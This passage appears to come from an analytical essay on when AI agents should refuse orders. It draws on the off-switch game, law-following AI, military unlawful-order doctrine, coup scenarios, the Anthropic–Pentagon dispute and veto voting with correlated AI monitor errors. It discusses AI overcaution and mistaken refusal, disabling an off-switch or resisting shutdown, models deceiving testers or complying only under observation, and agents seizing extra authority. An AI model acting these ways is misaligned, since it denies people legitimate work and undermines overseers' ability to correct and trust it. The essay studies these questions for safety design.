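μ is the machine's best estimate of the value, and σ² measures its uncertainty. Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the machine's best guess. E[π′] measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises. The first part of the formula is the benefit of the human's knowledge, which grows with the machine's uncertainty. The second is what the machine would lose if the human overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

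Making a machine less certain can make it less useful, because a machine that has no idea what the human wants can't work out which action to propose. In this game, the human is also the machine's only source of information. If the machine could learn about the accounts elsewhere, it might gain by disabling the switch, finding out and then deciding for itself. Language models don't usually calculate expected values before acting, so the game is a better guide to what developers should train a model to do than to what it will do.

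### When obedience costs the human

The human in the off-switch game only answers yes or no. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a human who gives orders, some of them mistaken. In each round, the human orders one action from a list, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The robot doesn't know what the human values, but it can learn from the orders.

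A robot that always obeys can do no better than the orders it receives. If a supervisor kept accounts with unspent credit in fifty earlier jobs and then orders such accounts deleted, the order may well be a mistake, and a robot that learned from those jobs could avoid the mistake. Milli and colleagues proved that the ideal learning robot does better than a blindly obedient one unless the human always gives the best order, but it must sometimes disobey to do so.

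In their simulations, the robot had ten possible actions, each with ten features that the human might care about. As the robot learned more about what the human wanted, it obeyed less, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human. Disobedience could help more when the human made more mistakes, but the robot also learned more slowly then, because poor orders are weaker evidence of what someone wants.

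The proof assumes that the robot's model includes everything the human cares about. When Milli and colleagues left some of these features out of the model, the robot became less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant features, the robot became more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed.

Suppose an agent has learned to weigh storage costs against unspent credit, but has no concept of privacy. The supervisor orders it to delete a few accounts with large credit balances because their owners have asked for erasure. Nothing in the agent's model could justify this order, so the agent concludes the supervisor made a mistake. Its refusal would look well reasoned, even though the supervisor may have a legal duty to delete the accounts.

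Milli and colleagues suggest a way for the robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their test, and calculates how often its model would have led it to follow an order it had just received. If it would often have disobeyed, the model probably lacks something important, and the robot continues to obey. In the simulations, this method did better than ordinary learning when features were missing and just as well when none were. The trial period is risky if one of the first ten orders could delete a company's records, but an agent could do the same calculation on past orders without carrying them out.

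The paper recommends that robots err on the side of obedience until their models of people improve. An AI agent that gets an order that makes no sense to it therefore has reason to ask what it has missed. To refuse, it needs a more specific reason, such as that the order would break a law or harm someone.

### Replacing the people who could refuse

Both models assume that the human means well, but another argument for refusal concerns people who don't. Abusing power has usually required the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers, officials and clerks, some of whom may refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems did such jobs, a leader might need almost nobody's consent.

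In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone. Anthropic's constitution addresses this danger by comparing Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. The passage quoted in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) says Claude should not help anyone gain power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. An article for Brookings, the US think tank, likewise describes the main danger as an AI that does exactly what people ask, at scale and without mercy.

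Many people can provide strong protection even if each of them usually obeys. Suppose a plan needs twenty officers, each of whom has a 10% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If a single AI model replaces them and also has a 10% chance of refusing, the plan goes ahead 90% of the time. The model would have to refuse about 88% of the time to provide the same protection.

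A real plan can succeed despite one refusal, officers influence one another, and the obedience experiments suggest that many people would obey. But the calculation shows why copying human levels of obedience into an AI system could remove much of the protection that refusals provide. If every agent runs on the same model, an argument that persuades one will probably persuade the rest.

One objection to letting AI agents refuse to help with illegitimate concentrations of power is that someone has to decide what counts as illegitimate. Soldiers who refuse an order act on their own conscience, but a million copies of Claude would refuse because of choices that one company made in training. An AI that refuses to help with a coup could, with a different constitution, refuse to help an elected government carry out a policy that its developer dislikes. Publishing the rules at least lets outsiders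 object to them, but it doesn't give the public a vote on them.

### Obedience within the law

One way to limit the developer's influence is to use the law as the standard. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design AI agents to obey the law, even when users want them to break it. They focus on agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts. A human employee who receives an illegal order has reasons to refuse, including conscience and fear of prison. An AI agent trained only for loyalty, which they call an "AI henchman", has neither.

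One proposal is that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons. An agent could then itself break the law, but would gain no rights to property or free speech. The duty to obey the law would be strictest where the agent exercises state power. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a shorter version of the argument, proposes that the government should have to verify that agents obey the law before giving them such power.

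The law has clear advantages over an agent's own ethics as a standard for refusal. Legislatures make it in public, courts settle disputes about it, and voters can change it. A supervisor can also predict what a law-following agent will refuse. For example, if a court has ordered the company to preserve its customer records, a lawyer could tell the supervisor beforehand that the agent won't delete them.

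The law is often unclear, and an agent that refuses everything possibly illegal would block a lot of sound work. An agent could give advice when the law is uncertain and refuse only when an action is clearly illegal, as a careful employee would. This wouldn't help when the law permits something terrible. Governments have also passed laws that required people to take part in persecution, and an agent that strictly followed the law would have obeyed them.

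Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts much of the legal proposal but doubts that developers can make obedience to the law last. In safety tests, capable models have deceived people and ignored explicit prohibitions. A model could therefore obey the law during evaluation and break it when oversight weakens, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". The problem applies equally to a model trained to follow its own ethics or a supervisor's orders, which is a reason to monitor agents under any of these standards.

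### The case for always deferring to legitimate humans

Others argue that an AI should never refuse a human who has the authority to give the order. Developers can't yet verify what a model values or how it will judge an unfamiliar case. If its judgement is bad, people are protected mainly by their ability to direct it, and each permitted refusal weakens that protection. Training a model to refuse some orders may also make it less obedient in general, including when someone tries to correct it. Courts, elections and their own superiors also already constrain legitimate leaders.

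The general idea of human control over AI has political support. On 30 November 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement that covers human oversight.

Keeping humans in control doesn't settle which humans should prevail. When a general orders an AI to seize the parliament, both the general and the legislators are human, and an AI that obeys helps take control from everyone else. Refusing limits the general's authority but, in one sense, protects human control.

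Refusing to act also leaves the supervisor with more control than resisting a stop does. If Claude declines to delete some records, the supervisor can still delete them by hand, use another program or retrain the model. If Claude prevents the supervisor from shutting it down, the supervisor may have no remedy. Developers can therefore permit some refusals while requiring every agent to accept being stopped.

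This distinction weakens as people depend more on AI. A supervisor can delete a few records by hand, but a government whose army consists of machines couldn't replace them with human soldiers overnight, so the machines' refusal would decide the outcome. The strongest reply to the many-hands argument is that this dependence, which makes an AI's refusal valuable in a coup, would also make a mistaken refusal disastrous in a war.

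### Manifestly unlawful orders

Armies have long had to combine obedience with a duty to refuse. Under the US *Manual for Courts-Martial*, soldiers may infer that a military order is lawful, and they disobey it at their own risk. The inference doesn't cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. A soldier who obeys an unlawful order has a defence unless the soldier knew it was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

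The soldier therefore bears most of the risk of misjudging an order, as the table shows.

| Type of order | If the soldier obeys | If the soldier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No offence | The soldier can face punishment |
| Unlawful, but not obviously | The soldier usually has a defence | No offence, if the court agrees that the order was unlawful |
| Manifestly unlawful | The soldier can face punishment | No offence |

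In 1956, Israeli border police killed dozens of Arab villagers at Kafr Qasim for breaking a curfew they didn't know about. In a well-known description of the standard, an Israeli court later wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has something like a black flag flying over it. Article 33 of the International Criminal Court's statute treats any order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful.

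The most famous American case is that of Lieutenant William Calley. In 1971, a court-martial convicted him of murdering at least 22 civilians at My Lai in Vietnam. Calley said he had followed a captain's orders, and his lawyers argued on appeal that the standard for judging this defense should allow for soldiers of limited understanding. The court upheld the conviction because even the least intelligent soldier would have known that killing unarmed villagers, including infants, was illegal.

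The standard asks soldiers to refuse only in extreme cases, because an army can't function if every order is open to debate. The earlier decision rule, which weighs the harm from blocking a sound order against the harm from obeying a bad one, gives a similar result. If a mistaken refusal in battle could lead to as many deaths as an unlawful attack, the soldier should refuse only if the order is more likely unlawful than not. If it could lead to nineteen times as many, the soldier should be at least 95% sure the order is unlawful before refusing.

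In a June 2025 survey of 818 active-duty members of the US military, four in five recognised a duty to disobey unlawful orders, while 9% said they would obey any order. Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso of the University of Massachusetts Amherst ran the survey and reported the results in The Conversation.

Applying the principle is harder. In a 2006 survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq by a US Army mental health team, 28% of the soldiers and 31% of the marines said they had faced ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond. Only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. The questions were about general conduct rather than orders, but the answers suggest that knowing a rule doesn't guarantee that a soldier will act on it under pressure.

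### How far the military standard transfers to software

The idea of refusing only clearly wrong orders transfers fairly well to AI agents. It leaves most human orders in force and doesn't require an agent to settle difficult legal questions. Developers can also test a model on thousands of unlawful orders before deploying it and measure how often it refuses, which no army can do with its soldiers.

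The way armies enforce the standard won't work for AI agents. A soldier has a personal reason to think carefully, because both obeying and refusing can lead to prison. A model has no such reason, since its user loses the work if it wrongly refuses and someone else suffers if it wrongly obeys. Legal responsibility has to fall on the people and companies that build and deploy the model, who can then decide how much testing it needs.

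An agent may also miss wrongs that would be obvious to a person on the scene. The soldiers at My Lai could see whom they were shooting, but an AI that assigns targets might receive only a list of coordinates, and the person giving the order could describe a village as a barracks. That person could also reword the order on a private copy of the model until it no longer looked unlawful. A soldier usually hears an order only once, and can remember any earlier versions.

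But unlike most soldiers in combat, a software agent can often pause without losing much, so pausing and refusing can have separate thresholds. With the figures used earlier, a 0.04% chance of harm is enough to justify a pause. Once the supervisor has reviewed and confirmed the order, a lasting refusal needs much stronger evidence, because it also means a loss of human control.

The supervisor's answer should also change the agent's estimate of harm, but asking the same person again protects against error much better than against bad intent. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the order is harmful, and an honest supervisor confirms 90% of sound orders and, by mistake, 10% of harmful ones. After the confirmation, the chance of harm falls to 0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9), or about 5%. If a dishonest supervisor confirms harmful orders as readily as sound ones, the confirmation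 gives the agent no information and the chance remains 30%.

### When the chain of command doesn't work

These rules all assume that the agent can reach someone with the authority to answer. *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) examines scenarios in which powerful AI systems serve governments, armies and AI companies. In some, the chain of command is compromised or too slow to respond, or it is unclear who is in charge.

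In one scenario, General Rennick commands a corps of armed robots through a coordinating AI. The general tells the AI that foreign intelligence has compromised the civilian government, and orders it to occupy the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon, jam congressional communications and disperse protesters. The order comes close to being manifestly unlawful, and a soldier who received it would have good reason to refuse.

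In a second version, Rennick also presents a memo from the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch. The memo concludes that the operation is lawful under the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops at home in some emergencies. The memo is authentic, but the AI considers its reasoning unsound and has no other evidence that anyone has invoked the Act. The AI also doesn't know that the new head of the office is an associate of Rennick's. It may be helping with a coup if it obeys, but refusing would mean placing its own reading of the law above that of the office with the authority to interpret it.

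The military standard doesn't clearly settle this case, because the memo makes the order look less obviously unlawful. But the AI could avoid some of the legal question by checking facts that the general doesn't control. The Insurrection Act requires the president to issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse. If there is no public proclamation, the AI has a reason to pause that doesn't depend on its opinion of the memo. It can then ask the president's office for confirmation through a channel that Rennick can't alter. The same approach would help with the dormant accounts if someone stole the supervisor's password. The AI could confirm the request by phoning another manager, since the thief could answer any message sent to the supervisor's account.

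Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has taken over its normal chain of command, for example by stealing the model. It still may not deceive people or resist shutdown, which limits the damage if it is wrong about the takeover. But the withdrawal rule also lets an attacker disable an honest organisation by planting false evidence that its leaders are impostors. The evidence therefore has to be strong, and the organisation needs a way to prove its identity outside the agent's ordinary messages.

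A different problem arises when humans are slow to respond. Suppose an executor discovers that an automated process is corrupting customer records, and the only person who may authorise a repair is asleep. Silence isn't approval, so the executor shouldn't make the repair. It could pause the process if the company has already given it that power, since a pause is easy to undo. If pausing would also do harm, the company needs to have named a deputy or set the limits of emergency action beforehand. An agent that takes extra authority whenever its superiors are slow to respond would be easy to manipulate, because someone could deliberately keep them busy.

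Authority may also be unclear. The head of finance might order an agent to delete the dormant accounts while the head of legal orders it to keep everything. If neither outranks the other, the agent shouldn't choose the order it prefers. It should keep the accounts and ask for a decision, since the company can still delete them later. OpenAI has a comparable rule that its model should default to inaction when the highest-ranking principles OpenAI has set conflict. This works only when inaction is the safer choice. If two commanders give a drone swarm conflicting orders during an attack, waiting might be the worst option.

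A working chain of command can also give a lawful order with an intolerable result. In another of Davidson's scenarios, machines carry out all US military orders without question. Thousands of officers each command part of the force, so directing all of it requires many people to cooperate. An AI receives a lawful order to connect the whole force to one terminal. Anyone who had that terminal, including a thief, could direct the entire military without any safeguards.

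The many-hands argument gives the AI grounds to refuse, because the order would remove the last people who could object to an abuse of power. Neither obedience to the law nor the manifestly unlawful standard does. But if the AI refuses, a private developer's rules override a lawful decision about how the country organises its defence. The AI could explain the danger to the officials and insist that the person with final authority confirm the order in writing. If they still want the terminal, the only remaining protection is a law already banning such systems.

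### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought over a similar question, whether a supplier may restrict a government's lawful uses of AI. In 2025 Anthropic had signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department. Its terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to seek contracts that allowed any lawful use, and the department asked Anthropic to drop both limits.

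On 26 February, Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesperson, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he described as illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and wouldn't let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. On this view, Congress and the courts set the limits on the military, and a supplier with its own limits could endanger troops by withholding a tool during an operation.

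Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and pointed out that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he argued that today's AI isn't reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement. He also argued that surveillance law hadn't caught up with the technology. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

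The two sides therefore disagreed less about what the military should do than about who should have the final word. If the department had no interest in either use, the limits would have barely restricted it at the time. But accepting them would have let a company set limits on lawful use, and other suppliers might have asked to do the same. Anthropic's argument is strongest on surveillance, where a practice can be legal only because it was impossible when the law was written. The department's argument is strongest on the question of authority, because voters can remove a government but have no such power over a company's board.

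On 27 February, President Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon up to six months to replace them. Hegseth announced the same day that the department would treat the company as a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order while it considered the case.

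A government can plan around a limit in a contract much more easily than around a refusal by an AI agent. It knows about the limit before signing, can ask a court to interpret it and can choose another supplier. An agent that refuses during an operation may surprise everyone who depends on it.

A supplier is also harder to replace than an AI agent, which gives it bargaining power that the agent lacks. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to replace Claude. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* cites an NBC News report that Claude had become a crucial part of Maven, the software company Palantir's military intelligence program. Customers can weaken this kind of veto by keeping a second supplier ready. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's decision.

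The contract mattered more because Claude's constitution may not apply to military versions of the model. Anthropic wrote it for its "mainline, general-access Claude models" and acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* concludes that the right to refuse, which Anthropic compares to a soldier's, doesn't cover the version the military uses. That is stronger than the statement it quotes, which is only that a military model "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Either way, a government or the public can't assume that a model will refuse an unlawful order just because its developer's published rules call for refusal. They would need to know which rules the developer used for that model and how it behaved in tests.

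## Deciding how many must agree and how long they have

No veto holder refuses every order it should, so a designer may give the veto to several and must then decide how many have to agree. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared two ways of combining the judgements of people who make mistakes. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a polyarchy approval from any one of several decision makers is enough. The hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

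Every extra required approval is another chance to reject a project, good or bad. Suppose each reviewer approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and two reviewers decide independently. If both must approve, 64% of good projects and 9% of bad ones go ahead. If one approval is enough, the figures are 96% and 51%. The better arrangement depends on how many projects are bad and how serious each kind of error is.

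A chain of AI agents that looks like a hierarchy works like a polyarchy if the planner can take a refused order to another executor. Even if each of ten independent executors refuses 80% of harmful orders, there is an 89% chance that at least one will accept a given harmful order.

Committees lie between the two extremes because they approve a project if it gets a set number of votes and reject it otherwise. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) treat the committee's size and the number of votes required as choices, and weigh errors against the cost of more reviews.

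### Voting rules for three veto holders

Suppose three veto holders each block 80% of harmful orders and 2% of sound ones, as in the earlier one-holder example, and their errors are independent. If any one of them can veto, a harmful order passes only when all three miss it, which happens 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the time. Together they also block 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, of sound orders, since each of those needs all three to let it through.

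If two of the three must agree to veto, a harmful order passes when at least two miss it, which has a 10.4% chance (0.2³ + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8). They block a sound order when at least two wrongly object to it, which has a 0.12% chance (0.02³ + 3 × 0.02² × 0.98).

| Votes needed to veto | Harmful orders that pass | Sound orders that the holders block |
|---|---|---|
| One holder, acting alone | 20% | 2% |
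| Any one of three | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 0.12% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.0008% |

The two-vote rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single holder. Whether to require one vote or two depends on the stakes. In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 orders would each cause a $500,000 loss, and each false veto costs $200. Missed orders and false vetoes together cost about $10.4 million with a single holder, $5.2 million with the two-vote rule and $1.6 million if any one of the three can veto.

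If a false veto costs $200, the any-one rule is the cheapest of the three-holder rules when the expected harm from an unchecked order is above about $120. Between about $0.60 and $120, the two-vote rule is cheaper. For example, if one order in 1,000 would cause a $10,000 loss, the expected harm is $10 an order, so a veto should require two votes. These figures exclude the cost of running three checks, which could easily exceed the benefit for cheap, routine orders.

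### Voting in industrial shutdown systems

Chemical plants and oil platforms use the same voting rules for automatic shutdowns. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) explains that "2oo3" means two out of three devices must vote for a shutdown before it happens. Engineers distinguish a spurious shutdown, which corresponds to a false veto, from a dangerous failure, in which the device doesn't respond to a real hazard.

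According to GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, the two-out-of-three (2oo3) design tolerates both a sensor that misses a real danger and one that raises a false alarm. Suppose three sensors monitor a vessel that should shut down when the pressure reaches 50 bar, and two must agree to shut it down. If one sticks at 20 bar, the other two can still stop the process. If one wrongly reads 60 bar, it can't stop the process alone.

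Spurious shutdowns can also be a safety problem. ONR's *Safety systems* (2024), guidance from Britain's nuclear regulator, warns that they force operators to restart the plant more often, which can be more dangerous than running it. Operators may also stop believing that shutdowns are responses to real faults. Similarly, supervisors who see hundreds of false vetoes could start to override every veto.

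A gate also has to count the votes and act on the result. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that this gate is a single point of failure that extra agents can't fix. If it fails on 1% of orders and lets them through, the share of harmful orders that pass the any-one rule rises from 0.8% to about 1.8%.

### When veto holders share mistakes

The figures for three holders depend heavily on their checks failing independently. In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several checks fail together. For example, three enforcers that read the same incomplete account list would all miss the unspent credit.

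Reliability engineers often describe this with the beta-factor model. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, define β as the fraction of a component's failures that are common-cause failures. If a component fails at rate λ, its common-cause failures occur at rate βλ and its independent failures at rate (1 − β)λ.

Each veto holder in the example misses 20% of harmful orders. If half of those misses have a shared cause, β is 0.5, and 10% of harmful orders get past all three holders. Independent misses add only about 0.1 percentage points, so the any-one rule lets through about 10% of harmful orders, instead of the 0.8% it would let through if all misses were independent. Adding more holders of the same kind barely helps, since ten of them would still let 10% through. They would also block 18% of sound orders if their false vetoes were independent.

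Shared misses also change which rule is best. The two-vote rule now lets through about 13% of harmful orders, only three percentage points more than the any-one rule, and still blocks far fewer sound ones. The any-one rule is now cheaper only if the expected harm exceeds about $390 an order, up from $120. If half of the false vetoes also have a shared cause, the two-vote rule blocks about 1% of sound orders instead of 0.12%, because the second vote adds little check on the first.

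Independence is hard to achieve even with valves and detectors. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations and estimated β values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, higher than the 5% to 7% in an earlier industry handbook. The causes included shared designs, harsh environments and maintenance procedures, which all have counterparts in AI systems.

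### How far AI models' errors overlap

Language models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when their designs and developers differed. Better models might therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

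A large panel can contain surprisingly few independent opinions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence related to another, such as whether it followed from it or contradicted it. The number of effective votes, n_eff, depends on the number of judges, k, and the average correlation between their errors, φ:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

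With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges at that correlation couldn't raise the figure above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Some of these errors are debatable, because the answer counted as right was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

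In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) convert Kohli's result into a β of about 0.46, assuming that each reviewer misses 10% of faults. This is close to the value of one half in the example above. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 gives an expected range of 0.005 to 0.05 for electronic systems of different designs. Ghanem and Al-Bander call the comparison indicative because Kohli's judges weren't auditing agents.

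Using models from different developers may do very little to prevent shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs of models on true and false claims, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But both models in a mixed pair still accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another way of reading the models' judgements, mixed pairs did slightly worse.

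The reason is that two models can miss the same order by coincidence as well as through correlation. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of harmful orders and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss an order is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For two holders that each miss 20%, reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers joint misses from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but cutting each holder's misses to 15% lowers joint misses to 6.8%. A designer who accepts a weaker model for the sake of variety can therefore end up with more missed orders.

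Pairing an AI judge with a different kind of check helps more than adding a second AI judge. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and half of each judge's misses were also missed by the other. Both missed 5.2% of the actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of 174 fixed rules missed 13.4% on its own, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

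The result doesn't prove that rules and judges fail independently, because the sample was too small and nobody was trying to evade the checks. The rules also missed 53% of harmful actions in a set from a field they weren't written for. An extra package of rules reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A developer should therefore choose a new check by how many of the existing checks' misses it catches, rather than by accuracy alone.

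Pairwise correlations can understate how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found that the correlations understated this rate by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 on open-ended problems such as mathematics and coding. On multiple-choice questions, at least one model was nearly always right.

A majority can outvote a model that has the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. A rule that lets any one holder veto would act on a lone correct objection, but also on every lone mistaken one.

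For the dormant accounts, a fixed rule and one model judge, either of which could block the order, would probably catch more mistakes than three copies of the model would, and cost less.

### How nuclear launch crews vote

Nuclear command is the most developed example of dividing authority over an action that nobody can undo. The system has to prevent unauthorised launches without letting a single person block an authorised one. For the Minuteman III, the US land-based long-range missile, the steps are roughly as follows:

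1. The president, who alone can authorise the use of US nuclear weapons, gives the order. The codes for enabling and launching the missile come from the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command, according to Air Force Global Strike Command.
2. A two-person crew in an underground launch centre enables the missile, which an Air Force officer compares to cocking a pistol.
3. Both crew members turn their keys and switches at the same time. This sends one launch vote.
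4. The missile launches only when a second crew has also voted.

The two-person rule is enforced partly by the layout of the room. According to the National Park Service, the switches at Delta One, a former launch centre in South Dakota, were 12 feet apart, so one person couldn't turn both. The second vote could come from another launch centre or an airborne command post. Many other US nuclear weapons have had coded locks, called permissive action links, which prevent the people who hold a weapon from using it until they receive the code.

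A launch centre can also try to inhibit a launch, but F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button* explains that several centres can override it if the launch is authorised. A single crew can therefore neither launch a missile alone nor permanently veto a launch that the others accept as authorised.

Requiring two crews gives strong protection against a rogue one. If one crew in 10,000 would attempt an unauthorised launch, the chance that two independent crews would both do so is one in 100 million. But a convincing forged order could deceive both crews at once, which is why the codes matter.

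### The dispute over submarine B-59

A famous nuclear veto may have depended on who happened to be aboard a submarine. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships and aircraft were pursuing the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, helped dissuade him.

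Peace News reports that Savitsky needed the consent of the two other senior officers to fire. Wikipedia's *Soviet submarine B-59* adds that on the other three submarines in the group, only the captain and the political officer had to agree, and that B-59 had a third veto because Arkhipov was aboard.

Orlov and two other officers, Leonenko and Mikhailov, agree that Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared while the submarine was submerged, then changed his mind and surfaced. Their accounts leave it unclear how much Arkhipov influenced that decision. Peace News concludes that he probably played an important part.

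Arkhipov described a different moment of danger in a 1997 talk quoted by History News Network. He recalled aircraft flying 20 to 30 metres above the surfaced submarine, shining searchlights and firing over 300 shells. He said the blinded captain could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and nobody would then have asked whether the aircraft had been firing at the submarine or around it. The National Security Archive, which published the talk in English, says the talk implicitly confirms that Savitsky could have used the torpedo. But Arkhipov played down both his own role and how close Savitsky came to firing.

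Memories recorded decades later are weak evidence that a third required vote prevented a nuclear attack. The officers' judgments were also far from independent, because they all endured the same failing air conditioning and explosions and had no news from Moscow. A third officer with the same information adds less protection than an independent one would, though one who stays calm can still prevent an attack.

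### Major Hering's question

In 1973, Major Harold Hering, a US Air Force officer training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

The launch procedure doesn't answer Hering's question. A crew compares the codes in the message with codes it already holds. A match shows that the order is authentic, but not whether the president is sane, has the right facts or has made a wise decision. Adding a third or tenth crew to check the same codes wouldn't change that.

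One reason to limit crews to this check is that they sit underground without the intelligence needed to judge an attack. Another is that the US wants its enemies to believe that an authorised order will be carried out. Crews still have a legal duty to refuse a manifestly unlawful order, but the codes don't help them recognise one. Any reliable check on the decision itself has to come earlier, from people who know the facts and can question the president.

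AI agents that check only credentials have the same gap. Suppose three gates each verify the supervisor's digital signature on an order to delete 40,000 accounts. Any one of them can stop the order if a thief forged the signature badly, but all three will let it through if the supervisor signed it by mistake. For such mistakes, β is 1, and the second and third gates add no protection.

At least one veto holder therefore has to examine the content of the order, for example by reading the credit balances. This also applies when two people must approve, because if the second person sees only that a colleague has signed, the second signature mostly reflects the first. The second approver should see the list of accounts and the reason for deleting them, preferably before learning what the first approver decided.

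### Deadlines and what silence means

A veto holder may not answer in time, so the designer has to decide in advance whether silence counts as consent, as a refusal or as a reason to ask someone else.

Suppose a supervisor fails to answer 30% of requests before the deadline and, when answering in time, catches 80% of harmful orders and wrongly blocks 2% of sound ones. If silence counts as consent, 44% of harmful orders go ahead, compared with 20% if the supervisor always answered in time. If silence counts as refusal, only 14% go ahead, but the system blocks about 31% of sound orders.

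If silence gives no clue about whether an order is harmful, deciding whether silence should block or allow an order is the same as deciding whether to ban that type of order or let it all through. With the earlier figures, silence should block orders with a one in 1,000 chance of a $500,000 loss but allow routine orders with an expected loss of ten cents.

Silence can be informative, because someone may have caused it. If silence counts as consent, an attacker or a careless planner can get an order through by sending the supervisor too many requests to answer. If it counts as refusal, the same overload can only delay the work. This is a good reason to treat silence as refusal for anything irreversible, even when treating it as consent works slightly better on average.

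An escalation can also go unanswered. One of Yang's judges often answered "review" instead of blocking an action. It missed 1.4% of harmful actions if "review" counted as stopping them, but 9.8% if it didn't. A company with nobody to do the reviews should use the second figure, unless its software holds the action until someone answers.

When several holders vote, a missing one changes the voting rule. If a veto needs two of three votes and one holder is offline, counting its silence as consent means both remaining holders must vote to block an order. With the earlier error rates, 36% of harmful orders would then pass, compared with 10.4% when all three vote. If the missing vote counts as a veto, either remaining holder can block the order, and 4% of harmful orders pass, but the holders also block 4% of sound ones.

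Under ONR's guidance, when engineers suspend one channel of a safety system for maintenance, the remaining channels shouldn't have to agree unanimously to shut down the plant. Any suspension should also have a time limit, built into the equipment where practicable. A company that switches off one of its AI checks for an upgrade could likewise set a time limit, after which the software restores the check or stops accepting irreversible orders.

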